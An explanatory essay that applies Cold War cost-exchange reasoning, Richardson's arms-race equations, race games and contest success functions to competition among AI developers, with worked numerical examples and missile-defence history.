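# Cost-exchange in the race between AI developers: what an advance costs, what it costs a rival to answer it, and how this shapes speed and caution

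## AI developers as rivals, and the cost of answering an advance

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers and investors, and some people expect the winner to gain political or military power as well. When one company pays for a better system, the others must decide whether to respond and how much a response is worth to them. The cost-exchange ratio compares what one developer pays for an advance with what a rival pays to cancel it. Cold War planners used the ratio to compare the cost of a missile with the cost of stopping it. If cancelling an advance is cheap, the lead does not last, and this affects how fast developers want to go and how careful they can be.

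### The competitors and their choices

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft as the main competitors of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Baidu also release models. Governments take part by subsidizing their own firms or limiting the chips that foreign firms can buy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on simulation games about AI development, describes races between companies acting alone, between state-backed companies, and between states.

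The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given moment, and a follower is any developer behind it. The frontier is the capability level of the leader's system. The leader can change within days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Carbon on an independent index of model ability. Training a flagship model takes longer than eight days, so these dates show how closely the companies follow one another but are little evidence of what it costs to follow.

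An advance requires compute, research, data and staff. Compute means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power to run them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that compute is Anthropic's largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 with other infrastructure included, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Research produces better training methods, which get a more capable model out of the same chips. Data is what a model learns from. Staff do the research, and their hours matter as well as their number. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pressed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks. AI systems now do part of the research themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and reads the prospectus as claiming that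 the company will lose to its rivals without it.

A rival can respond to an advance by matching it, overtaking it, obstructing the leader, slowing down or giving up. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to compete. It can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leader does, copy the leader's innovations, or use the leader's models, for instance by training on text they generate. Epoch AI thinks only the first offers a chance of getting ahead, while the other two mainly help a developer catch up.

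Obstruction means making the leader's progress slower or more expensive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as two players in a game played once, and finds that both choose sabotage even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

Slowing down became a public proposal in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding speed down so that safety can keep up, rather than racing to develop as fast as possible. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace alone. A developer that gives up chasing the frontier can still sell cheaper systems for simpler work.

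### The ratio and its direction

Suppose a leader pays 10 units of money for a three-month lead, meaning that a follower would need three months at its ordinary pace to reach the leader's current level. If the follower can erase this lead by paying 4, the cost-exchange ratio is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5. Answering an advance costs less than making it when the ratio is above 1, and more when it is below 1. After four such exchanges, the leader has spent 40 and the follower 16, and neither is ahead.

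The ratio used here is the cost of an advance divided by the cost of answering it. The order needs to be stated because writers on missile defence have taken it both ways. If the attacker's new missile is the advance and the interceptor is the answer, a cheap missile gives a ratio below 1. But the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* disputes critics who treated Reagan's "Star Wars" shield as the advance and Moscow's countermeasures as the answer. Cheap countermeasures then give a ratio above 1, although both results mean that attack costs less than defence.

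Both numbers in the ratio are marginal costs, so they cover only the next step and exclude earlier spending. The leader may already have spent 100 on its systems, but only the 10 for the new lead enters the ratio. Marginal costs also change from one step to the next. The follower might close the first two months of the gap for 1, using well-known methods, and then have to pay 3 to close the last month.

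The cost ratio should be considered alongside what a competitor gains by winning or leading, whether profit, market share or power. At a ratio of 2.5, the leader pays 10 for an advance that the follower can match for 4. The leader's spending is still sensible if the lead brings in 15 before the follower arrives, and the follower should pay 4 only if drawing level is worth more than 4. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* similarly criticises headlines that compare a $2 million naval interceptor with a $2,000 drone, because the comparison obscures the value of the defence.

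The size of that prize is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog essay from before the release of GPT-5, argues that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich, but others caught up and the balance of power between countries hardly changed. It treats nuclear weapons as different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a developer two years behind in AI has a somewhat worse AI. The essay allows one exception, a threshold past which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. That exception looks less remote now that a leading company bases its business plan on AI-driven research, though the plan is not evidence that a sharp threshold exists. Slower mechanisms could also make a lead last. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on the follower.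 *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds that first-mover advantages, the extra gains from arriving before rivals, do not always exist, and that an AI race may have no finishing line. Developers might still hurry to stay ahead in a race without a finishing line, especially when the gap is small.

### Fast or slow: a game for two developers

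A developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do. A best response is the choice that serves a developer best, given its rivals' choices. In an equilibrium, every developer's choice is a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its choice alone.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a small game. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. The players are two countries, but the arithmetic works equally well for two companies. Each player chooses a slow or a fast pace without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one goes fast, the slow one still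 arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either goes fast, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of catastrophe.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, two slow developers each expect 6. If only one goes fast, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c, and the slow one expects 4 − c. If both go fast, each expects 6 − c. The table shows the results for a small and a larger danger, with a developer's own payoff first and its rival's second.

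| Own choice | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, c = 1 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Fast, c = 1 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Slow, c = 3 | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Fast, c = 3 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

With c = 1, going fast is the best response whether the rival goes slow (7 rather than 6) or fast (5 rather than 3). Both go fast and get 5, though each would get 6 if both went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a mere promise to go slow is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

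With c = 3, slow is the best response to slow (6 against 5) and fast is the best response to fast (3 against 1). The game now has two equilibria, which makes it a coordination problem of the kind game theorists call a stag hunt. Both players prefer the slow equilibrium, but neither can be sure the other will go slow. The game changes in this way once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from being the only one to speed up, which is 2 in this example.

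The result depends on one fast developer causing all the danger and a second adding none, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list for revision. Suppose instead that c is 1 with one fast developer and 4 with two. Against a fast rival, going slow then gives 3 and going fast gives 2, while against a slow rival, going fast is still better. Each developer therefore does best by doing the opposite of its rival. This is the game of chicken, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt as a classic social dilemma.

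Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it. They argue that its supporters overrate the gains, underrate the dangers and overlook that racing makes opponents race too. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before building alone is worse than nobody building. Let p be the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes a catastrophe, W the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and zero the value if nobody builds. Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 per cent; at 99 times, it is 1 per cent. A commenter objected that the people in charge may value winning far more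 than this, since a superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. That seems right, because the threshold depends on how the decision-makers themselves weigh the two outcomes, which nobody can work out from the technology.

If the danger is small enough, there may be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn only 1 each. Theorists call this a deadlock, in which both sides prefer the race. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping a final loss. Safety is the better joint outcome once the risk of that loss exceeds about 13 per cent, even though unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

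Real developers also choose more than once. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation unravels from the end backwards. Without a known end, the threat of future retaliation can sustain it, provided that players care enough about the future and can detect a breach. Abraham and colleagues add that AGI would end the game whenever it arrived, so returns along the way matter. If each side fixes its pace in advance and AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability q, mutual slowness is an equilibrium when

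(1 − q)/q × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is a developer's interim return when both go slow and F its return when it alone goes fast. In the example with c = 1 the bracket equals 1. At q = 0.9, the slow pace must bring in at least 0.11 more per round than breaking away would. At q = 0.5 it must bring in 1 more. For companies that sell access to their newest models, it is hard to see why going slow alongside a rival would earn more than pulling ahead, so on this condition restraint looks difficult in a prisoner's dilemma. Retaliation eases the demand: with AGI far enough off, it is enough that C exceeds what each side earns when both go fast.

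The cost c falls all at once, on arrival. Models that follow a race through time instead use a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. With a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is about 82 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, set the hazard at zero while the frontier stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and can grow with the frontier's distance from it.

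### How an AI advance differs from a missile

Unlike a missile, an AI advance can earn money. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, well above what it spent on compute. It made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter, although it had an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. If the leader in the earlier example earns 7 from its lead, its net cost falls to 3, and the ratio, now 3 to 4, favours the leader. If it earns 12, its net cost is negative and the ratio is meaningless, so it is cleaner to leave earnings out of the ratio and count them as part of the prize. Earnings also make it possible for both rivals to gain from a race. Two countries that add equally to their arsenals both spend money without gaining an advantage. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises more with its own capability than it falls with its rival's,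 so two firms that advance equally both earn more until disaster strikes.

Knowledge can also spill over to the rival at little or no cost. A published method or a visible success can save a follower many failed experiments, whereas a new missile does not make the interceptor cheaper. Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs to acquire part of its ability, also lowers the follower's costs. Part of the leader's 10 therefore pays for work that the follower doesn't have to repeat, which is why the follower pays only 4. The saving is greatest for a follower that only wants to catch up. If overtaking the leader costs 12, the ratio for that response is 10 to 12, or 0.83, meaning that beating the advance costs more than making it did.

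An AI advance can endanger both sides, including the developer that made it. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growing use of AI in its own research may advance capabilities faster than its safety work. In missile defence, an interceptor destroys the warhead, but an AI developer that catches up with a rival removes the rival's advantage and leaves its system running. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most advanced system, so a follower adds no danger by catching up but adds some if it overtakes the leader above the safety threshold. If each powerful system is dangerous in itself, even catching up adds danger.

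Applying the ratio to AI developers is an analogy that has to be tested. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that, even for missiles, the reasoning assumes the adversary knows the true ratio. For AI, the cost of an advance is hard to isolate. Anthropic's $8.95 billion, for example, covers both training new models and running existing ones for customers. The two sides are also not fully separate. Google competes with Anthropic but owns about 13.7 per cent of it, sells it computing power and resells its models, so some of what Anthropic pays to get ahead of Google is income for Google.

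## Cost-exchange reasoning in Cold War arms races

In the 1960s the United States had to decide whether to defend its cities against Soviet nuclear missiles. Interceptors could stop some warheads, but the Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles, so the decision came to depend on how much each side's next step would cost. If the missile is the advance and the interceptors are the answer, the cost-exchange ratio is the cost of the missile divided by the cost of the interceptors, and a ratio below 1 favours the attacker. Pentagon analysts usually divided the defender's cost by the attacker's, so their "2 to 1" against the defence is a ratio of 0.5 here.

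### Why one missile could call for interceptors at many sites

An attacker can choose its targets after the defender has placed its interceptors. Suppose that ten cities need protection, that interceptors never miss, and that each one can protect only the city where it stands. The defender needs five interceptors at every city, or 50 in all, to stop five missiles, because all five may be aimed at the same city. A sixth missile requires ten more interceptors. If a missile and an interceptor cost the same, the ratio of the attacker's added cost to the defender's is 1 to 10, or 0.1. AI developers don't face this problem, since a company has to match a rival's model only once.

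Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, analysed Nike-X, the missile defence that the US Army was developing, for the Pentagon. He describes it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). Each interceptor had a range of eight nautical miles and about an even chance of destroying whatever it engaged. The Army's study assumed that the Soviet Union would send two missiles at each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that the radar could not tell from a warhead. A site with 40 interceptors could therefore fire two at each of the 20 objects. On these assumptions, Nike-X greatly reduced the number of deaths.

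Kent objected that the study gave the United States the last move. Soviet planners would watch the batteries go up one by one and adjust their attack, either by sending missiles to undefended cities or by sending three to a defended one. The chance of a site stopping both of two warheads was 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, but it would have nothing left to fire at a third. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, accepted the objection and told the Army to redo its study.

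A later calculation in the RAND memoir estimates the value of moving last. Kent imagined a Soviet defence of 200 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of a kill, facing 1,000 American warheads aimed at 1,000 targets. If the defenders fire without knowing where each warhead is going, they save 14 per cent of the total value of the targets. If the attacker gives up 20 warheads to make room for 400 decoys, the defenders save 11 per cent. If there are no decoys and radar reveals each warhead's destination in time, the defenders can concentrate on the 200 warheads headed for the most valuable targets and save 32 per cent. The interceptors are the same in every case, so a ratio calculated from hardware prices alone would not reflect most of the difference.

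### What Prim–Read theory computes

Robert Prim and Thornton Read, two analysts at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already worked out how to place interceptors against an attacker that moves last. Their method gives each defended target a price, p, the number of warheads an attacker must use to be sure of destroying it. The price is proportional to the target's worth, W, so the ratio W/p, which they called λ (lambda), is the same for every defended target. Each warhead then has the same expected return at any defended target, so the attacker gains nothing by studying the layout and switching targets.

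Take a target with a price of four and interceptors that hit half the time. The first warhead should have one chance in four of getting through, which takes two interceptors. If the target survives, the second should have one chance in three, the third one in two, and the fourth meets no defence at all. The expected return is a quarter of the target's worth each time. For the second warhead, for example, it is 3/4 (the chance that the target is still there) times 1/3. The total number of interceptors is

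I = −ln(p!) / ln(1 − P),

where P is an interceptor's chance of a kill and p! is the product 1 × 2 × ... × p. The factorial appears because the chances of getting through multiply to 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, or 1/p!. With p = 4 and P = 0.5, the formula gives about 4.6 interceptors. Nobody can fire 0.6 of an interceptor, and later analysts amended the method to deal with whole numbers. Nine decoys on every missile multiply the requirement by ten, to about 46.

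Kent applied the method to a simplified United States with 200 million people in 1,600 areas, half of whom lived in the 400 largest. Without a defence, 400 Soviet missiles could destroy those 400 areas. He then set λ at 100,000 people per missile, which meant defending 625 areas. With this defence, the same level of destruction took 1,000 missiles, but the defence needed around 11,000 interceptors, or about 18 for each of the 600 extra missiles it forced the Soviet Union to build. Even if the radars cost nothing, a missile would have had to cost more than 18 times as much as an interceptor for the defence to cost less than the extra missiles.

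### What it cost to cancel a missile

*Damage Limiting* (1964), a declassified study for Brown's office, put the cost of an interceptor at $1.25 million and that of a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million, or 20 times as much. At those prices, the interceptors in Kent's example would have been slightly cheaper than the missiles they offset. But each defended area also needed a central radar installation costing $400 million. In one layout covering 30 areas, radars accounted for $12 billion of the $16.9 billion total.

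The study estimated how much the United States would have to spend on shelters, interceptors and bomber defence to offset one more Soviet missile. That cost depends on how much of the country the defence is meant to save. The last column divides $25 million by that cost.

| US industry surviving | US population surviving | Cost of cancelling one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
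| 50% | 62% | $80 million | 0.31 |
| 60% | 69% | $140 million | 0.18 |
| 70% | 75% | $260 million | 0.10 |
| 80% | 82% | $500 million | 0.05 |

Nike-X therefore had no single cost-exchange ratio. A government that would accept the loss of half its industry faced a ratio six times better than one that wanted to keep 80 per cent. The Soviet Union would have had the same difficulty with a similar defence. The analysts estimated that cancelling one American missile, which cost about $30 million, would cost the Soviet Union $65 million if half of its industry survived and $750 million if 80 per cent did.

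The American position looked much better if US missiles could destroy Soviet ones before launch. With three Soviet missiles at each launch site, cancelling another dollar of Soviet spending cost the United States about 90 cents at 50 to 70 per cent survival (a ratio of 1.1). The Soviet Union could counter this by spreading its missiles out. With only one at each site, the American cost at 70 per cent survival rose to $3 (a ratio of 0.33). The 90 cents is a marginal cost that leaves out the submarines and hidden missiles the United States could not strike first. With those included, the United States would have paid $3.30 for each Soviet dollar at 70 per cent survival, even with three missiles at each site. The approach also fails if the Soviet missiles have already been launched.

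Kent's larger study, dated September 1964, put the cost of saving 70 per cent of the population at $28 billion. Its published ratios of American to Soviet cost were 0.8 at 70 per cent survival, which made defence slightly cheaper than attack, and 1.7 at 90 per cent. According to the RAND memoir, the team realised belatedly that the official exchange rate for the rouble had made Soviet missiles look too expensive. At American prices the figures became about 2 and "probably" 6, which correspond to cost-exchange ratios of 0.5 and 0.17. At 70 per cent survival, the choice of exchange rate therefore determined whether defence or attack was cheaper. The revised figures rest on Kent's recollection more than 40 years later, by which time he had lost many of the graphs.

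All these estimates assume a competent attacker. *Damage Limiting* includes a case in which Soviet planners still aim at the most valuable cities, even though those cities are defended. In that case, a $15.1 billion programme saves up to 35 per cent of American industry, 28 percentage points more than against the best Soviet plan. This partly supports Costlow's objection that cost-exchange reasoning assumes an adversary who knows the true ratio, although it would be reckless to plan a defence around Soviet mistakes.

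The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the defence protects, which was far greater than the price of any missile. The National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) puts the price of one nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it at between $10 million and $100 million, and the loss it could cause at roughly $500 billion, counting each life at $1 million. Even $500 million to cancel one missile is cheap compared with such a loss. The economic case against Nike-X therefore had to rest on the Soviet response. If the Soviet Union would respond by adding another missile for $25 million, the United States would have spent its money without saving anyone.

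### Restraint in one system, construction in others

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, concluded from the revised figures that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He told Kent that critics of a defence that saved 70 per cent would point to the 60 million dead. That year's planning memorandum no longer listed limiting damage among the stated strategic aims, and McNamara turned to a treaty against nationwide defences. In June 1967 he put the argument to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, who rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow.

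Three months later McNamara announced a missile defence after all. Sentinel was to give American cities a thin defence against China, which did not yet have a missile able to reach them. Congress and the military chiefs had pressed for a defence, and a presidential election was a year away. Politics explains much of the decision, but the decision did not simply contradict the cost figures, because a defender can afford an unfavourable cost ratio against a much poorer opponent. Sentinel would have cost far more than the Chinese missiles it was meant to stop, but the United States could have afforded it.

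In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was to protect missile silos instead of cities. Silos are easier to defend because the country doesn't need to save all of them. The defender can move last, choosing which silos to protect after seeing the attack, so the attacker can't know in advance which ones will be defended. Meanwhile, from 1970, the United States deployed missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target, partly to overcome Moscow's interceptors. A defender might now have to stop three or more warheads from a single new missile, which made the cost ratio for defending cities even worse.

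The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The American site, in North Dakota, operated for only a few months and closed in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The high cost of defence relative to offence had helped to prevent a large defence of cities, though how much is hard to say, because many scientists also doubted that the system would work and the Vietnam War was consuming the defence budget. Both governments kept adding warheads, which seemed cheap compared with the defences needed to stop them.

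### Nitze's test for a new defence

President Reagan revived the idea of a national shield in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, set two conditions for deploying it, according to a *Time* report a week later. The defence had to be able to survive a direct attack, since otherwise it would be a tempting target, and adding more defence had to be cheaper than adding the means of defeating it. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes a later statement of the second condition, that the defence be cost-effective "at the margin".

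Under this test, the defender is the side that advances, so a new defence passes only if the cost-exchange ratio is below 1. Nike-X would have failed. *Damage Limiting* estimates that $17.4 billion of missile and bomber defence would raise the number of missiles needed to destroy half of American industry from 210 to 410. The Soviet Union could have bought the extra 200 for $5 billion, which gives a ratio of about 3.5.

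Nitze needed the test because the administration wanted a shield and deep cuts in missiles at the same time. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he looked forward to a transition in which offensive arms shrank as defences grew. A week later Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, recorded privately that officials had trouble reconciling the two goals, and that Soviet leaders were saying they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead. If Nitze's condition were met, each new missile would cost more than the defence that cancels it, so building more would be a losing response and giving them up in a treaty would become more attractive.

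Congress wrote the criteria into law, and no SDI system ever met them. Passing the cost test would not have been enough to justify a shield, because the test covers only the cost of additions. A shield with ruinous starting costs could pass if adding to it were cheap. A favourable ratio also would not remove a separate problem that Kent raised in the 1980s, that a partly effective shield could make a first strike more tempting. Such a shield would stop little of a full attack but might stop the ragged retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its missiles.

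### How one side's spending feeds the other's

The ratio describes one exchange. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the whole sequence. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his equations for two rivals with arms levels x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

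The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", because a side's own arms are a burden that slows further growth. The constants g and h stand for grievances that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no arms. The equations contain no prize and no contest success function, the formula that turns the competitors' efforts into their chances of winning, so they describe how each side reacts but not whether reacting is worth the cost.

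The race comes to rest when both rates of change are zero. Solving the two equations gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

With positive coefficients, this resting point is reachable and stable only if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients. If kl is larger, each increase brings a larger one in return and spending grows without limit.

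Let a = b = 2 and g = h = 10. When k = l = 1, each side's spending settles at 10/(2 − 1) = 10. When k = l = 1.9, not quite double, spending settles at 10/(2 − 1.9) = 100, which is ten times as high, and takes ten times as long to settle. When k = l = 2.1, spending never settles. Starting from zero, however, each side's spending after two units of time is about 18 if k = l = 1.9 and about 22 if k = l = 2.1, so an observer in the early years of a race could easily fail to tell whether it will level off.

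Stability depends on k and l only through their product, so a race can be stable even when one country reacts strongly, if the other reacts weakly enough. With k = 3 and l = 1, for example, the first side settles at 50 and the second at 30. Adding competitors makes a race less stable. If three countries each react with strength 1.1 to both of the others, with fatigue of 2, their race is unstable, although any two of them alone would each settle at about 11.

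The cost-exchange ratio enters through k. Suppose that x and y measure money, that a country insists on cancelling a share s of whatever its rival buys, and that it faces a ratio R. Each unit its rival spends then requires s/R units in response. At rest, Richardson's first equation makes x rise by k/a for each unit of y, so

k = as/R.

With a = 2 and full cancellation (s = 1), a ratio of R = 2 gives k = 1. If the answer becomes nearly twice as expensive, R falls to 1.05 and k rises to 1.9. When this happens to both sides, it produces the tenfold increase in the example above. At R = 1, there is no longer a resting point.

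This derivation assumes that each side's purchases are a separate problem for the other. In missile defence, both sides' spending concerns the same warheads, so the two ratios are reciprocals. If it costs the United States $5 to cancel $1 of Soviet missiles, it costs the Soviet Union 20 cents to cancel $1 of American defence. If both sides insist on full cancellation, kl therefore equals ab, and with any grievance on either side, spending never settles, whatever the ratio. The ratio determines who pays more, in this case the United States by five to one. The race can stop only if at least one side accepts less than full cancellation. McNamara did this when he gave up the goal of limiting damage, which amounts to lowering s.

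The share s is a choice, and it differs among AI companies too. It is close to 1 for a company that feels obliged to match every model a rival releases, and low for one content to sell cheaper systems for simpler work. When answering a rival is costly, the first company spends more but the second may stop responding, so the same cost-exchange ratio can speed up a race or end it.

### Do rivals really react to each other?

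Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two opposing alliances from 1908 to 1914. The spending grew exponentially, as his equations allow, and he took this as support for the model. But many other processes produce the same curve. Smith notes that each country's spending could grow exponentially because of its own arms industry and military lobby, regardless of what its rival spent, or because both countries were responding to a third.

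Later researchers estimated the equations statistically to check whether one country's arms helped to predict the other's. They had to choose how to measure arms, which exchange rate to use, how long a reaction takes and over what period to treat k and l as constant. A failed test might mean that the theory is wrong or that one of these choices was, and a successful one might come from trying specifications until something fits. A country's spending in one year also usually predicts its spending in the next very well, so the rival's spending adds little to the prediction. The coefficients are ambiguous too; a, for example, could measure fatigue, the speed at which a country approaches a planned level, or bureaucratic inertia.

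Most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were the promising exception. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted an action-reaction pattern better than most, but the relation seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both became openly nuclear powers. Richardson claimed less for the equations than some of his followers did, saying they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

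The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the idea of a Soviet-American spiral on different grounds. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, complained that nobody had made clear whether the race was in budgets, launchers, warheads, explosive power or the quality of weapons. He also disputed the popular account that American planners drove the race by always overestimating future Soviet forces and buying too much in response. In the sequel, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, he reported on 51 forecasts that US defense secretaries had given to Congress. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and more than the top in 42. The actual increase in missiles averaged at least double the forecast.

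These figures weaken the claim that American forecasts were constantly too high after the early 1960s. They do not show how the United States would have responded to accurate forecasts, which Wohlstetter treated as a separate question. He argued that even a correct forecast of a large Soviet build-up need not lead to an American one, because the United States would still have to decide whether responding was worth the sacrifice. His main example was McNamara, who gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason against building a thick missile defence. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on defending the continent against bombers, partly because it underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make those defences inadequate.

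Wohlstetter also claimed that American strategic budgets had been falling since the mid-1950s, so the word "race" did not fit. Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes the long dispute that followed. He had criticised others for being vague about what they were measuring, but the choice of measure matters for his own argument too. By the early 1970s the United States had stopped adding land-based missiles but was fitting several warheads to each, so its arsenal could grow while its budget shrank. Falling spending rules out a runaway race in spending, but it is compatible with a race in capability in which each step becomes cheaper. This distinction also matters for AI, where the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly.

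The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American critic of the action-reaction view, adds cases in which the Soviet Union did not respond to American action, and others in which it acted although the United States had not. It concludes that the United States was never the lead cause of an action-reaction race, but accepts that the two countries' programmes did interact. That concession is compatible with much of Richardson's model. The United States built multiple warheads with Moscow's interceptors in mind, which was a reaction to a particular Soviet programme even if no fixed k would have predicted it. The evidence seems to fit rivals who react only to advances that threaten something they care about and that they can afford to answer.

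### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain before the First World War came close to having a fixed k. From 1889 its policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, a rule that Smith cites as a historical example of Richardson's reaction functions. Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He wanted about two-thirds of Britain's strength, which he thought would make attacking Germany too risky.

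In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that it made older ones, including Britain's own large stock, far less valuable. Germany could now compete ship for ship in the new class. When British politicians feared in 1909 that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, they ordered eight dreadnoughts instead of four. By 1912 Britain had replaced its old rule for fleet size with one that required 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany alone had.

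No shipbuilding programme could meet both countries' targets, so the race had to continue until one of them changed its target. If Germany has 10 ships, Britain wants 16. Germany then wants two-thirds of 16, or 10.7, so Britain wants 17.1, and so on. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.6 × 0.67, or about 1.07, which corresponds to kl being slightly larger than ab.

Germany gave way in its naval race with Britain before the First World War. A German battleship cost broadly as much as a British one, so a bad cost-exchange ratio does not explain why. But Germany also had to pay for an army that could face France and Russia, and its central government had trouble raising new taxes, while Britain depended on its navy and was prepared to pay for it. From 1912 the German army had first claim on new defence funding. In February 1913 Tirpitz said that he could accept a ratio of 10 German ships to 16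 British, which was almost exactly the British standard. The two countries had no naval agreement, and an attempt to negotiate one had failed the year before.

War still came in 1914. The alliances' total military spending, which Richardson used to test his model, kept rising while the naval race eased, as the continental powers enlarged their armies.

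## How spending turns into a chance of winning

Contest theory, a branch of economics, starts with the prize, which Richardson's equations leave out. Each competitor decides how much to spend and cannot get the money back if it loses. The amount it spends depends largely on the shape of the contest success function, which links spending to the chance of winning.

### Three contest success functions

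Gordon Tullock, an American economist, proposed the standard formula in 1980 for people competing for a political favour. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, restate it for two bidders. If they make efforts x and y, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r measures how decisive extra effort is. A bidder that puts in twice its rival's effort wins 59 per cent of the time at r = 0.5, 67 per cent at r = 1 and 89 per cent at r = 3. The fraction can also represent a share of the prize, which fits a market divided between companies better than it fits a race to a single breakthrough.

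Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so a side that spends nothing is sure to lose to a rival that spends a dollar. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

In the difference form, k measures decisiveness. With k = 0.04, an effort of 20 against 10 wins 60 per cent of the time, and 200 against 100 wins 98 per cent. Tullock's ratio formula with r = 1 gives 67 per cent in both cases. Under the difference form, a side that makes no effort against an effort of 100 still has a 2 per cent chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suited open battlefields and full information, and that the difference form suited conflicts in which the loser has refuges or the winner gets tired and distracted.

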